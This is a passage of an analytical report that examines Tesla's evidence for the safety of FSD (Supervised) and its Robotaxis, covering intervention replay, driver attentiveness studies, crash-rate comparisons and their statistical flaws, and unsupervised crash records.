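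The formula is approximate for other reasons too. Some interventions cause crashes, for instance when a startled driver brakes and the car behind doesn't, and those crashes wouldn't happen without a supervising driver. Customers also choose when to use FSD. If they switch it off before a junction that it usually gets wrong, no failure is counted, but an unsupervised car would have to drive through the junction.

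### Replaying what the driver prevented

Engineers can estimate the share of interventions that prevented a collision by *counterfactual replay*. Say a car drifts towards a cyclist and its driver steers away with a second and a half to spare. The engineers rebuild the scene in a simulator, start it just before the takeover, and let the software keep driving. The car might brake half a second later, or it might hit the cyclist. They repeat this with different reactions from the cyclist, record how often the car hits the cyclist and how hard, and do the same for every other intervention.

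Waymo published *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues) in 2020. The paper covers 6.1 million miles with trained drivers at the wheel and 65,000 with no one there. It lists 18 real contacts with other road users or objects, many of them very minor, and another 29 that occurred only in simulations of what would have happened if the driver hadn't taken over. Counting only the real contacts would have missed more than 60% of the total.

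The main difficulty in replaying a takeover is guessing how other people would have reacted. The real cyclist saw the car swerve away, but in the replay the car keeps coming, and the cyclist might brake, speed up or fail to notice. The guess matters more the earlier the driver took over, because the simulation has to run for longer. A replay of FSD also depends on generated camera images, which can make a crash look like a near miss.

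If few interventions prevent crashes, small errors in the simulator can greatly distort the estimate of how many do. If one intervention in 1,000 really prevented a crash, 10,000 replays should produce 10 crashes. A simulator that wrongly adds a crash to one in 200 of the harmless cases would add about 50 more, making the software look six times as dangerous as it is. One that misses half of the real crashes would make it look twice as safe. Tesla has plenty of cases to replay, since at April's 29 million miles a day, the tracker's rate would mean about 15,000 critical disengagements by customers daily. But more cases only reduce sampling error, so Tesla would also have to show how often its simulator gets the outcome wrong.

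### How well people watch

Replay covers only mistakes that a driver reacted to, so its results depend on how well drivers supervise the car. Several studies have examined this.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, and MIT's AgeLab filmed 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for about a month each (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021, *Disengagement from Driving When Using Automation During a 4-Week Field Trial*). Ten volunteers drove a Volvo that steered and controlled its speed, and ten drove a car that controlled only its speed. By the end of the month, drivers using the Volvo's system were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of inattention, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Ten drivers are too few for a precise estimate, but the change over time is useful evidence because a study of first-time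 users would not have shown it.

In *A Model for Naturalistic Glance Behavior Around Tesla Autopilot Disengagements*, Morando, Gershon and colleagues (2021), also at MIT, compared where Tesla owners looked before and after switching Autopilot off in 290 cases. Owners looked away from the road more with Autopilot on, and for longer at a time.

In an earlier and more encouraging MIT study, *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, Fridman, Brown and colleagues (2019) examined about 19,000 disengagements over more than 110,000 miles with Autopilot and concluded that drivers stayed alert enough to handle the tricky ones. But those drivers met a tricky situation about every nine miles, so they were regularly reminded to watch the system. Drivers whose system goes 1,750 miles between critical disengagements might get such a reminder only twice a year.

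Warnings help, though people adapt to them. In a study IIHS reported in 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for a month and received 3,858 attention warnings in about 12,000 miles. Over time they let fewer warnings escalate. IIHS interpreted this as people learning to do whatever stops the warnings, which in that car meant nudging the wheel. FSD now also tracks the driver's eyes with a cabin camera, which makes it harder to avoid warnings without looking at the road.

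Drivers who are watching the road may still fail to intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people on a test track supervise a car that drove almost perfectly for half an hour and then failed to avoid an obstacle. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and the researchers had explained the system's limits to some of them. Even so, 21 drivers (28%) crashed while looking at the obstacle, apparently because they expected the car to deal with it. The experiment used a single staged failure, so 28% is not an estimate of how often Tesla owners would crash, but the result is a serious problem for anyone who measures supervision by tracking drivers' eyes.

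### Tesla's studies of its drivers

Tesla reaches a more favourable conclusion in its European dashboard. Study 3 includes 28,307 lane changes by engineering drivers in Europe, 12,294 by hand and 16,013 with FSD. Tesla checked where each driver looked in the five seconds before the car crossed the lane line. It counted a glance at a side mirror, the rear-view mirror, a side window or the car's screen as a safety check.

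| Lane changes with at least one check | By hand | With FSD |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 90.7% | 92.4% |
| To the right | 81.4% | 91.8% |

Tesla calls this strong evidence against complacency. It is fair evidence that supervising didn't stop these drivers from checking. But Tesla had trained them and supervising the car was their job, so they are the people least likely to become complacent. Tesla says it gave regulators a separate document with consistent results from untrained drivers on demonstration drives. Those drivers were not yet used to the system, however, and in the IIHS study inattention grew over weeks.

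Tesla's own driver monitor, a neural network, also classified where everyone was looking. Counting glances at the screen as safety checks is questionable, because drivers using FSD may look at it to see what the car is about to do rather than to check traffic. If screen glances account for the ten-point gain on right lane changes, drivers may not have checked their mirrors any more than before. Publishing the results without screen glances would settle this.

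The dashboard does have some data on customers. In two months of late 2025, their cars made 513 million lane changes with FSD in North America, and 2.5% of these, or about 13 million, came within seven seconds of a warning about the driver's attention. Tesla takes this as a sign of high attentiveness, but there is no comparable figure for manual driving, and lapses too short to trigger a warning aren't counted.

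Study 4 concerns fatigue on North American motorways. The driver monitor registered 701 fatigue events in 1.58 million miles with FSD and 2,744 in 2.05 million miles of manual driving, so the rate with FSD was one third of the manual rate. People plausibly tire less when they aren't steering. But these FSD miles are only about one in 770 of the motorway miles that customers drove with FSD in the collision study, and Tesla does not explain how it chose them. The comparison also doesn't adjust for the time of day. If people prefer to drive by hand late at night, that alone will raise the manual rate.

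The way the monitor works could also favour FSD. Tesla says the monitor issues alerts for "fatigued driving patterns". If those include weaving within the lane, a drowsy person using FSD won't produce that pattern, because the software is steering. NHTSA has also written to Tesla with concerns about a feature that could encourage drowsy drivers to turn FSD on. A driver who nods while steering, sees such a prompt and follows it would add one fatigue event to the manual total and then supervise FSD while drowsy.

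Neither study measures how often drivers notice a mistake by the software and correct it in time. Tesla could estimate that from its recordings by timing how long drivers take to react once an error becomes visible.

### Fewer interventions, or less attention

Self-driving software becomes harder to supervise as it improves, which researchers have called one of the "ironies of automation" since the 1980s. A reviewer who often drives hundreds of miles with Tesla's FSD without stepping in admitted in Electrek to growing complacent, after more than a decade of telling others to be careful. The European Transport Safety Council has urged governments to take a precautionary approach to Tesla's system because of this kind of over-reliance, according to The Next Web.

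Interventions can fall because the software has improved or because drivers have become less attentive. Suppose the software makes 1,000 mistakes per million miles that call for an intervention, and one in 1,000 of them would end in a crash without one. Drivers who notice every mistake intervene 1,000 times. If they begin to notice only half, they intervene 500 times, and the software appears twice as good even though it hasn't changed.

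The formula can correct for this because it also includes crashes that happen despite supervision. The 500 missed mistakes cause half a crash per million miles on average, and adding that to the half that drivers prevented gives the correct total of one. But the correction needs a lot of driving. A company that tests a new version for a million miles with half-attentive drivers has a 61% chance of seeing no such crash. If it sees none, it will conclude that its software is twice as safe as it is. Tesla's fleet can cover enough miles to avoid this problem, as long as Tesla counts all the crashes and doesn't change the software too soon.

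A company can also measure drivers' attention directly by looking for software mistakes that nobody corrected. It could take a random sample of recordings, have reviewers mark every moment when a careful driver would have stepped in, and check how often the actual driver did. If drivers responded to 80 of 100 such moments, the true number of mistakes is about 25% higher than the intervention count. Repeating this for each software version would show whether the software is improving or drivers are paying less attention.

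## Crash rates of Teslas driven under supervision

Crash counts avoid many of the problems with disengagement counts, because whether an airbag deploys doesn't depend on how nervous the driver is. Tesla's strongest evidence for FSD comes from crash counts. Study 5 of its European dashboard compares the collisions of customers using FSD (Supervised) with those of customers driving Teslas manually. The comparison is large and fairly careful, and much better than the figures Tesla's executives quote in public.

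### 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles

Study 5 covers North America from January to October 2025. A *major collision* triggers an airbag or another restraint that cannot be reset. A *minor collision* triggers neither but changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. Tesla takes both definitions from a US federal regulation. It counts a collision as an FSD collision if FSD was active at any point in the five seconds before it.

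Customers using FSD had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles, or one every 5 million miles. Customers driving by hand, in Teslas with active safety features such as automatic emergency braking, had 12,668 in 24.99 billion miles, or one every 2 million. Tesla divides the collisions per mile with FSD by the collisions per mile without it to get an *incidence rate ratio*, which is below 1 when FSD has the lower rate.

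| Type of road | FSD, major collisions per million miles | By hand | Ratio (95% interval) | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) | 63% | 46% |
| Arterial | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) | 11% | 10% |
| Urban collector | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) | 22% | 33% |
| Local access | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) | 4% | 11% |
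| All | 0.200 | 0.507 | 0.39 | | |

Arterials are main roads for through traffic, urban collectors connect the parts of a town, and local access roads lead only to an address. For minor collisions, the ratios range from 0.41 to 0.52. Given the sample sizes, these differences are too large to be due to chance.

Tesla froze the data in October 2025 and spent several months auditing it with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. They checked which mode each car had been in, removed duplicate collisions and compared the rest with the telemetry that cars send to Tesla. This makes simple errors unlikely, but the audit could not have found collisions missing from the telemetry, and it does not account for who chose to use FSD or where they used it.

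FSD's record also improved away from highways, where its major collisions fell from 0.58 per million miles in 2024 to 0.34 in the same months of 2025, while the rate for manual driving barely changed. On highways, FSD's rate rose by 17%, which could be due to chance. A constant bias towards using FSD on easy trips would not explain the improvement away from highways. But FSD mileage grew about 4.5 times between the two years, so its users may have changed as well as the software.

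### Adjusting for the type of road

People used FSD mostly on highways, where collisions are rarest, and this alone makes its overall rate look better. The correction is to ask how many collisions FSD would have had if people had used it on the same mix of roads as they drive by hand. Multiplying each FSD rate by the manual share of miles on that type of road gives

0.118 × 0.457 + 0.144 × 0.100 + 0.383 × 0.330 + 0.597 × 0.113 ≈ 0.262 major collisions per million miles.

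After adjusting for the choice of roads, the crash rate with FSD is 48% below the manual rate of 0.507. The unadjusted difference is 61%, so about a fifth of the apparent benefit came from the choice of roads. With the same adjustment, FSD has 52% fewer minor collisions than manual driving.

On the roads where customers used FSD, people driving by hand would have had about 750 major collisions at their usual rates, compared with the 382 that occurred with FSD in use.

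### What Tesla cannot adjust for

Tesla says it cannot separate out four factors in its fleet-wide data: traffic density, weather and road surface, time of day and lighting, and the difficulty of the situations, such as how many unprotected turns or construction zones the cars encountered. It correctly describes the results as associations, not causal estimates.

All four could favour FSD, because the driver decides when to use it. Someone who sees snow on the road, for instance, may take the wheel. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, writes in *New Tesla FSD safety data* that FSD also reportedly switches off in sun glare. Glare is dangerous for human drivers too, so this moves some of the riskiest miles from FSD's total to the manual one.

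In Tesla's figures for the first quarter of 2025, people driving by hand had 0.24 major collisions per million highway miles, compared with 0.19 in the next two quarters, presumably because of winter weather. FSD had its lowest highway rate in that same winter quarter, 0.09 compared with 0.12 later. It seems more likely that people turned FSD off on the worst days than that it is unusually good in winter. FSD's winter rate is based on only 25 collisions, so it could also be luck.

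A single hidden difference would have to be very strong to explain the whole gap. Suppose 20% of manual miles were difficult but only 5% of FSD miles were. Difficult miles would have to be 11 times as dangerous as easy ones for FSD to have half the collision rate without making anyone safer. But the effects of smaller differences multiply. Three that each lowered FSD's collision rate by 20% would together lower it by 49%, which is the entire gap that remains after adjusting for roads.

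The FSD group also includes only cars with Hardware 4, which date from about 2023 or later, while the manual group includes much older Teslas whose emergency braking may be worse. Koopman adds that people who pay for FSD may be more mature drivers and live in richer areas with better roads.

In Study 3, Tesla does restrict both groups to Hardware 4 cars with FSD enabled, but only for lane changes. FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, while people driving manually had 528 in 106 million. FSD's collision rate was therefore 99% lower, compared with 52% lower for all minor highway collisions in Study 5. The most likely reason for such an extreme result is that people make the hard lane changes themselves, such as forcing their way into a queue for an exit.

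A randomised trial would avoid most of these problems. Tesla could offer a free month of FSD to a million randomly chosen owners and compare their major collisions with those of a million owners who got no offer. The trial would count every major collision, with FSD on or off, so people's choice of when to use FSD would not bias the comparison. If each owner drove 1,000 miles, the group without the offer would have about 500 major collisions. If the other group used FSD for 30% of its miles and FSD halved the risk, it would have about 75 fewer, which is 2.5 times the standard deviation of the difference between the groups.

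### The same record against other drivers

The ratios also depend heavily on which human drivers Tesla compares FSD with. The dashboard offers several choices, all using the same 382 collisions.

| FSD in North America compared with | Highway | Arterial | Urban collector | Local access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early Teslas without active safety, North America | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Teslas with active safety, North America | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
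| Teslas with active safety, Europe | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.96 |

On highways, Americans and Canadians using FSD had the same rate of major collisions as Europeans driving manually. Weighted by the roads Europeans use, FSD's rates were about 14% lower than theirs. European roads are safer for everyone, so FSD would probably have fewer collisions there than in North America, and the small difference does not mean it would bring little benefit. North American figures therefore cannot establish how much FSD would reduce crashes in Europe.

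Tesla has had European FSD customers since April 2026. *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that drivers in five countries had 12 collisions in 102.1 million km with FSD by late August, while hand-driven Teslas with active safety had 627 in 1,295.7 million km. Tesla calls this 4.1 times fewer collisions per km. It published the figure together with part of its April filing to the authorities, ahead of an expected EU vote on wider approval (Hesse, *Tesla legt neue Sicherheitsdaten zu FSD in Europa vor*, 2026). That vote may now take place on 15 December (ETSC, *Q&A*, 2026).

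The European ratio also shrinks when adjusted for road type. Cars using FSD had 3 collisions on highways and 9 elsewhere. At manual rates, the same mix of roads would have produced about 40 collisions, so the ratio is roughly 3.4 rather than 4.1. With only 12 collisions, the data are compatible with a ratio from about 2 to 6.5. Tesla's earlier figure, from July and based on 65 million km, was 5.2. The data cover April to August, so they include no winter driving, and all the drivers were new to the system.

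Alvarez also cites RDW's statement that Dutch customers had driven 24 million km by mid-June "without relevant incidents". At FSD's later European rate, about three collisions would be expected over that distance. Either the Dutch drivers had none by chance, or RDW does not count every collision as a relevant incident.

### Emergency braking, hard cornering and horns

In Study 2, Tesla substitutes more frequent events for crashes. Automatic emergency braking activated 74 to 84% less often per mile with FSD than with manual driving in North America. Braking harder than 3 metres per second squared fell by 58% on highways and 81% elsewhere, and hard cornering fell by a little over half. People also used the horn less, perhaps only because they feel less need to honk when they aren't steering.

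These measures show that the car drives more smoothly, but they are a weaker guide to crashes. In Tesla's own data, FSD's largest reduction in emergency braking (84%) was on local access roads, where its reduction in major collisions was smallest (40%). Emergency braking is mainly meant to help human drivers who aren't paying attention. It also relies on the same cameras as FSD, so it may miss the same obstacles.

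On local access roads in Europe, Tesla's engineering cars had 683 activations per million miles, slightly more than the 654 for customers driving by hand, though the engineering cars' figure comes from only 37 activations. Tesla discloses this result and writes that activations were 77 to 97% lower on every other type of road, but its table shows a 70% reduction for urban collectors.

### Seven, nine or ten times safer

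Tesla's public claims are much bolder than those in Study 5. In July 2025 its finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said a car on FSD was ten times safer. In November Musk showed shareholders a chart with the claim "85% less crashes", or about seven times fewer, according to Reuters (2026). Reuters asked 11 traffic-safety researchers to review Tesla's method. In an October 2025 report on Autopilot, its older and simpler system, Tesla had claimed nine times fewer crashes, down from ten times earlier in the year (Nedelea, 2025, *Tesla Says Autopilot Is Getting Better. But It's Crashing More*).

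Tesla also showed its public statistics to officials in Sweden and the Netherlands, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026). According to one slide, cars on FSD travelled more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver (Stan, *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data*, 2026).

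Tesla's November 2025 report gave 5.1 million miles per major collision for Teslas using FSD, 2.3 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features, and 699,000 for the American average (TeslaMagz's *Tesla FSD safety data goes public with real-time live counter*). The "seven times" figure comes from dividing the first number by the last, which gives 7.3. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.2, so most of the advertised benefit is the difference between Teslas and other vehicles and has nothing to do with FSD. Koopman makes the same point for highways, where he gets 1.8, in line with the ratio of 0.55 (about 1/1.8) in Study 5.

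#### Airbags against tow trucks

The American average also has a serious flaw, because it counts crashes by a different standard than Tesla uses for its own cars. According to its methodology page, Tesla divides all the miles driven in the United States by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes. That sample includes crashes in which at least one passenger car was towed away, whereas Tesla counts its own cars only if a restraint deployed.

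A driver who slides into a kerb and breaks a wheel needs a tow truck but probably won't set off an airbag. Tesla counts that crash for an average American car but not for a Tesla on FSD. Its American total also includes every vehicle involved in the sampled crashes. If a Tesla on FSD hits a van, and the van's airbag deploys and it needs a tow but the Tesla's airbags don't deploy, Tesla records no major collision. The same crash between two ordinary vehicles adds two to the American total.

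The federal data show which crashes set off airbags, so a like-for-like comparison is possible. Marco Benedetti, a University of Michigan researcher and former NHTSA statistician, made that comparison for Reuters and found a factor of about three instead of ten. Two other researchers checked his work. The same correction would reduce the newer factor of seven to between two and three.

The error also affects Tesla's other public figures. The federal data have no matching split between highways and other roads, or between major and minor collisions, so Tesla takes both splits from its own manually driven cars. It estimates the US rate of minor collisions by multiplying the flawed rate of major collisions by the ratio of minor to major collisions in those cars. Its claim of "seven times fewer minor collisions" is therefore not an independent finding.

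Tesla argues that the tow-away sample comes closest to its own definition. The main alternatives are a sample of all police-reported crashes, most of which damage only property, and a census of fatal ones. This is a fair reason to choose the sample, but not to count all the crashes in it instead of only those in which airbags fired. Tesla also notes that an estimated 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police. If comparable crashes were missing at that rate, the true American rate would be about 1.5 times as high, and FSD would look better than Benedetti's correction suggests. But crashes in which airbags fire are probably reported more often than most.

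#### New cars against old ones

According to Reuters, the average Tesla in the United States is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for all vehicles. Many of the older cars lack automatic emergency braking, which was associated with about 50% fewer rear-end crashes in an IIHS study. New cars from any maker would therefore have a lower crash rate than average. The American total also includes lorries and motorcycles.

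This criticism mostly doesn't apply to Study 5, and the one about airbags doesn't apply at all, because both of its groups are Teslas with active safety and the same definition of a collision. RDW took a similar approach, using data from the most recent Tesla models without FSD, according to its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. Tesla calls the comparison within its own fleet the "most direct and statistically valid" one, but still advertises the other comparison.

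#### What happened to the claims in 2026

In February Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion North American miles with FSD, or one every 5.3 million miles (Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*). By November it was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers. Motorhead (2026), a blog very critical of Tesla, argues in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* that the record is getting worse, citing a sharp rise in crashes in which airbags deployed between January and September.

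The share of FSD miles driven away from highways rose from 36 to 42% in a year, according to the blog, which may partly explain this. At the rates in Study 5, that shift would raise the overall rate of major collisions by about 7% without any change in the software. Determining whether FSD has become safer or more dangerous since 2025 requires rates by type of road, as in Study 5, and the distance people drove on each.

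### Crashes that Tesla's figures can miss

The remaining criticisms apply to both Study 5 and the public claims. The best known is that Tesla's five-second window is much shorter than NHTSA's 30-second one. For example, FSD might steer into a closed lane, and the driver might take over and hit a barrier eight seconds later while struggling to get out. Tesla's statistics would count that crash as manual driving, but it would be reportable to NHTSA if it were severe enough.

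A 30-second window would also be imperfect, because many people switch FSD off to park, and the 30-second rule would wrongly attribute their parking collisions to the system. Publishing the results for both windows would be better. Still, the five-second rule would account for all of FSD's advantage over manual driving on the same types of road only if it had missed about 370 major collisions, nearly as many as the 382 it counted.

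Severe crashes can also be missing from Tesla's data because they destroy the equipment that reports them. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes in which Tesla said that it never received data. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal raised the same problem in a letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). This favours Tesla in the comparison with the American average, since police records don't depend on a car's modem. In Study 5 it should affect both groups, so it distorts the ratio only if crashes with FSD are more or less likely to destroy the equipment than crashes without FSD.

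Study 5 doesn't count deaths separately, and its definitions of a collision can miss crashes with people outside the car. When a 1,900 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h, the impact slows the car by only about 2 km/h, far below the 8 km/h threshold. Unless a restraint fires, Tesla records neither a major nor a minor collision. Tesla alludes to this on its methodology page, which mentions "difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types" among fatal crashes. The software could therefore get worse at detecting pedestrians without raising the crash rate in Study 5.

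Outsiders could check some of this against the crash reports that Tesla files with NHTSA, but Tesla asks the agency to keep the important details confidential, which the senators say no other company regularly does. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported that redactions still limit what the public can learn from these records. The Dutch approval file is also sealed (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*).

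Secrecy also makes Tesla less credible when its numbers are good. "On the surface it looks like FSD is performing fairly well," Noah Goodall, a civil engineer who has published several studies of Autopilot, told The Verge in *Tesla fsd safety data flaws misleading*. But he put little faith in the figures because of what he called Tesla's past deceptions. Koopman went further, concluding that nothing useful could be learned from the public report. His conclusion is reasonable for the report he reviewed but too harsh for Study 5, which has raw counts, mileage and a matching definition for both groups.

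Tesla did not respond to Reuters' detailed questions. NHTSA did not address the findings and referred questions about Tesla's claims to the Federal Trade Commission, which declined to comment on the statistics. The senators then asked NHTSA to state by 6 July whether it had ever evaluated the claims, the five-second rule or the missing telemetry. The senators said the agency had recently described its crash reporting as an early warning of defects, not a tool for comparing safety records.

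### What insurers can and cannot see

Insurers' records are useful because they don't depend on Tesla's sensors or definitions. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI) compiles insurance losses by make and model from claims, and its sister organisation, IIHS, publishes them. Koopman describes Tesla's losses as "nothing special" and its record on injury and medical claims as lacklustre.

The insurance record is strong evidence against the claim in Tesla's public report that even Teslas driven manually go 3.3 times as far between major collisions as the average American vehicle. If that were true, their injury claims should be very low. Dividing 3.3 by three to correct for the tow-away crashes leaves a factor of about 1.1, which fits the insurance record much better.

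A comparison of insurance claims between makes is not strong evidence against FSD. In Study 5, FSD was on for about 7% of miles. If it halved the risk on those miles, Tesla's total claims would fall by about 3.5%, which is too small a change to detect in such a comparison. To measure FSD's effect, insurers would need to know whether it was on, or at least which owners subscribe. Tesla sells insurance itself, and Koopman suggests that it use its insurance records to estimate injuries and deaths.

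Koopman cites IIHS's conclusion that driver assistance features in general are conveniences, not safety features. The European Transport Safety Council also sees no convincing data that assisted driving adds to the benefit of emergency braking and lane-departure prevention, and it has asked RDW for the evidence behind the Dutch approval (ETSC's *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems*). Study 5 is relevant to that question because the cars in its manual group already have both features. FSD does far more than most driver assistance, so it might improve safety where simpler systems have not. But so far its benefit appears mainly in Tesla's own data, whereas the benefit of emergency braking shows up in police reports that no carmaker controls.

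Other carmakers' figures can't usefully be compared with Tesla's. General Motors claims no at-fault crashes in 700 million hands-free miles with its Super Cruise system, but Tesla counts collisions regardless of fault.

### How much of the record belongs to the driver

Even if every doubt about Study 5 were resolved in Tesla's favour, its results would still describe FSD with a person watching. RDW's reasons for calling the system safe depend on that supervision. RDW credits the system's "continuous strict monitoring of the driver" and describes the system as a supplement to the driver. Two former Tesla employees told Reuters that they had seen clips in which FSD failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks and the driver took over at the last second. Reuters did not see the videos. If such events happened, Study 5 would count those miles as collision-free.

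Supervising drivers could account for the whole benefit even if they rarely had to prevent a collision. People driving by hand would have had about 370 more major collisions than FSD users did on the same types of road. If supervising drivers prevented that many, or one every 5.2 million miles, the software alone would be only as safe as a Tesla driven by hand. An owner who drove 13,000 miles a year with FSD would have to prevent one major collision in 400 years.

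## Crash records of cars with no human driver

The crash record of an unsupervised car doesn't depend on how many mistakes a person caught, so it provides the most direct evidence about unsupervised driving. Tesla has little of this evidence. Its Robotaxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without a supervisor on board by the end of September 2026, while Waymo had driven 271 million by the end of June.

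### Tesla's Robotaxi record

Tesla's Robotaxi service began in June 2025 with an employee, the safety monitor, in the front seat of each car. The company started removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. Miles with a monitor count as supervised. Motorhead separates the two groups in NHTSA's crash files:

| | Monitor on board | No monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Miles | about 800,000 by mid-January 2026 | nearly 2 million by the end of September |
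| Crashes through September | 19 | 24 |
| Crashes with injuries | 2 | 1 |
| Crashes that sent someone to hospital | 1 | 1 |

The crashes without a monitor first appeared in May, at three a month, then rose to nine in August and fell to six in September. In July, according to Compton, Tesla claimed "zero notable incidents." At least six of these crashes had already happened, so Tesla evidently doesn't consider every reportable crash notable.

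The crash rate of Tesla's unsupervised fleet seems to have fallen, contrary to Motorhead's argument that crashes are increasing faster than mileage. Tesla announced the fleet's millionth mile on 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*), so the fleet had about 18 crashes in its first million miles and six in its second. If the risk had stayed the same, the chance of so few crashes in the second million would have been about 1%. Late reports could still narrow the gap.

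Most of the crashes with known details were slow. *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) describes five from December 2025 and January 2026. Robotaxis reversed into fixed objects at 1 and 2 mph, and collided with a heavy truck at 4 mph and with a bus while stationary. In the fifth crash, a car drove straight into a fixed object at 17 mph. The Cybercab had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). The four in driverless service happened at about 5 mph (8 km/h) or less, and the two with injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver (Webtekno, *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*).

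Outsiders have had trouble checking how serious the crashes were. In February, Gioino reported that Tesla was redacting its crash narratives in full, so the public could see a car's speed and what it hit but not how the crash happened. Tesla also originally listed only property damage from a July 2025 crash with an SUV at 2 mph, then revised the report to say that someone had gone to hospital.

Some newer narratives are public. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September, when a Robotaxi in Dallas hit a pothole at about 29 mph and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. Even full narratives need careful reading, because the operators write them. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to read narratives from every driverless operator. The automated car struck the other party in 26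 of the crashes, according to the contact data, but the model identified only seven of these from the text.

Motorhead found five crashes that happened while a person was driving remotely, three of them since January. In four, the Robotaxi had stopped or could not proceed before the remote driver took over. Tesla still reported the automated system as engaged in all five, and in two it left the remote operator out of the field for who was driving. More than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox, another robotaxi company, include no crash with a remote driver in control.

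### Whether Robotaxis crash four times as often as people

Early in 2026 several outlets reported that Tesla's Robotaxis crashed about four times as often as human drivers. The calculation divides 14 crashes by an estimated 800,000 miles, which gives one crash every 57,000 miles. According to Tesla's safety report, the average American driver has one minor collision every 229,000 miles, or about 3.5 in 800,000 miles.

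The Next Web attributed this rate to Tesla's "actual driverless fleet", but the cars had a monitor on board for nearly all of those miles. If the monitors prevented any crashes, there would have been more than 14 without them.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference. With 14 crashes, the 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to 7. But the two sides of the comparison don't measure the same thing, and correcting the mismatches moves the result in both directions:

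| Change to the calculation | Human collisions expected | Robotaxi crashes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 | 14 | 4 |
| Add 400,000 miles without a paying passenger | 5.2 | 14 | 2.7 |
| Use a human rate for city streets | 5.2 | 14 | 2.7 |
| Count only crashes that meet Tesla's definition of a minor collision | 3.5 | 3 to 8 | 0.9 to 2.3 |
| Correct the human rate for tow-away crashes | 1.2 | 14 | 12 |

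The mileage is an extrapolation from about 700,000 *paid* miles through November. If "paid" means with a customer on board, that figure leaves out trips to pick people up. The extra 400,000 miles in the table are only a guess at the miles driven on those trips.

The human rate also includes highways, but the early Robotaxis drove mainly on city streets. Manually driven Teslas have about 1.5 times as many major collisions per mile off highways as overall. The table is based on the assumption that the same ratio holds for minor collisions.

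The third correction matters most. A car that backs into a pole at 2 mph (3 km/h) can't reach Tesla's 8 km/h threshold for a minor collision, and few people would report such a bump. Of the five crashes Gioino describes, the one at 17 mph probably qualifies, and the ones with the bus and the truck might. If the other nine were similar, between three and eight of the 14 would qualify.

The last correction makes the Robotaxis look worse. It removes the roughly threefold inflation that tow-away crashes cause in Tesla's human rate.

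Applying all four corrections gives a ratio between about 1.2 and 3.1, before allowing for chance. The Robotaxis probably crashed somewhat more often than average drivers on similar streets, even with a monitor, but there is little good evidence that they crashed exactly four times as often.

Accounting for fault changes the comparison less than Tesla's defenders suggest. Tesla's count includes crashes for which the car was hardly to blame, such as a stationary Robotaxi's collision with a bus, but the human figures also include drivers hit by someone else.

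Gioino also gives a figure of eight times, based on one crash per 500,000 miles for the average American. That crash rate counts each crash once, however many vehicles are involved, while a fleet counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, a difference Waymo explains on its Safety Impact page. American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles in 2022, so the human rate is 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, compared with 1.9 crashes. Using the vehicle rate lowers the ratio from about eight or nine to about five. More than half of all crashes are never reported to police, so the true ratio is probably below three.

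### What two million miles can show

Manually driven Teslas have about 0.75 major collisions per million miles off highways. At that rate, a fleet would average 1.5 major collisions in 2 million miles, with a 22% chance of having none. Even if Robotaxis had no major collisions over that distance, their rate could still be twice that of manually driven Teslas. If their rate were actually half as high, Tesla would need about 27 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that it was lower.

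Less serious crashes are more common, but comparisons with human drivers depend on how many a person would report to the police. The Robotaxis' 24 crashes without a monitor amount to 12 per million miles. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an IIHS study, found that drivers in Austin had 3.5 police-reported crashes per million miles off freeways. If a reasonable person would have reported more than 29% of the Robotaxis' crashes, the Robotaxis did worse than those drivers, and if the share was lower, they did better.

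In the IIHS data, that share was 17% for Waymo's driverless cars and 37% for those of Cruise, which has since closed. NHTSA has raised its reporting threshold since those data were collected, so Tesla's reports should include fewer trivial bumps, and Tesla's share may well be above 29%. Full narratives would make it possible to check this.

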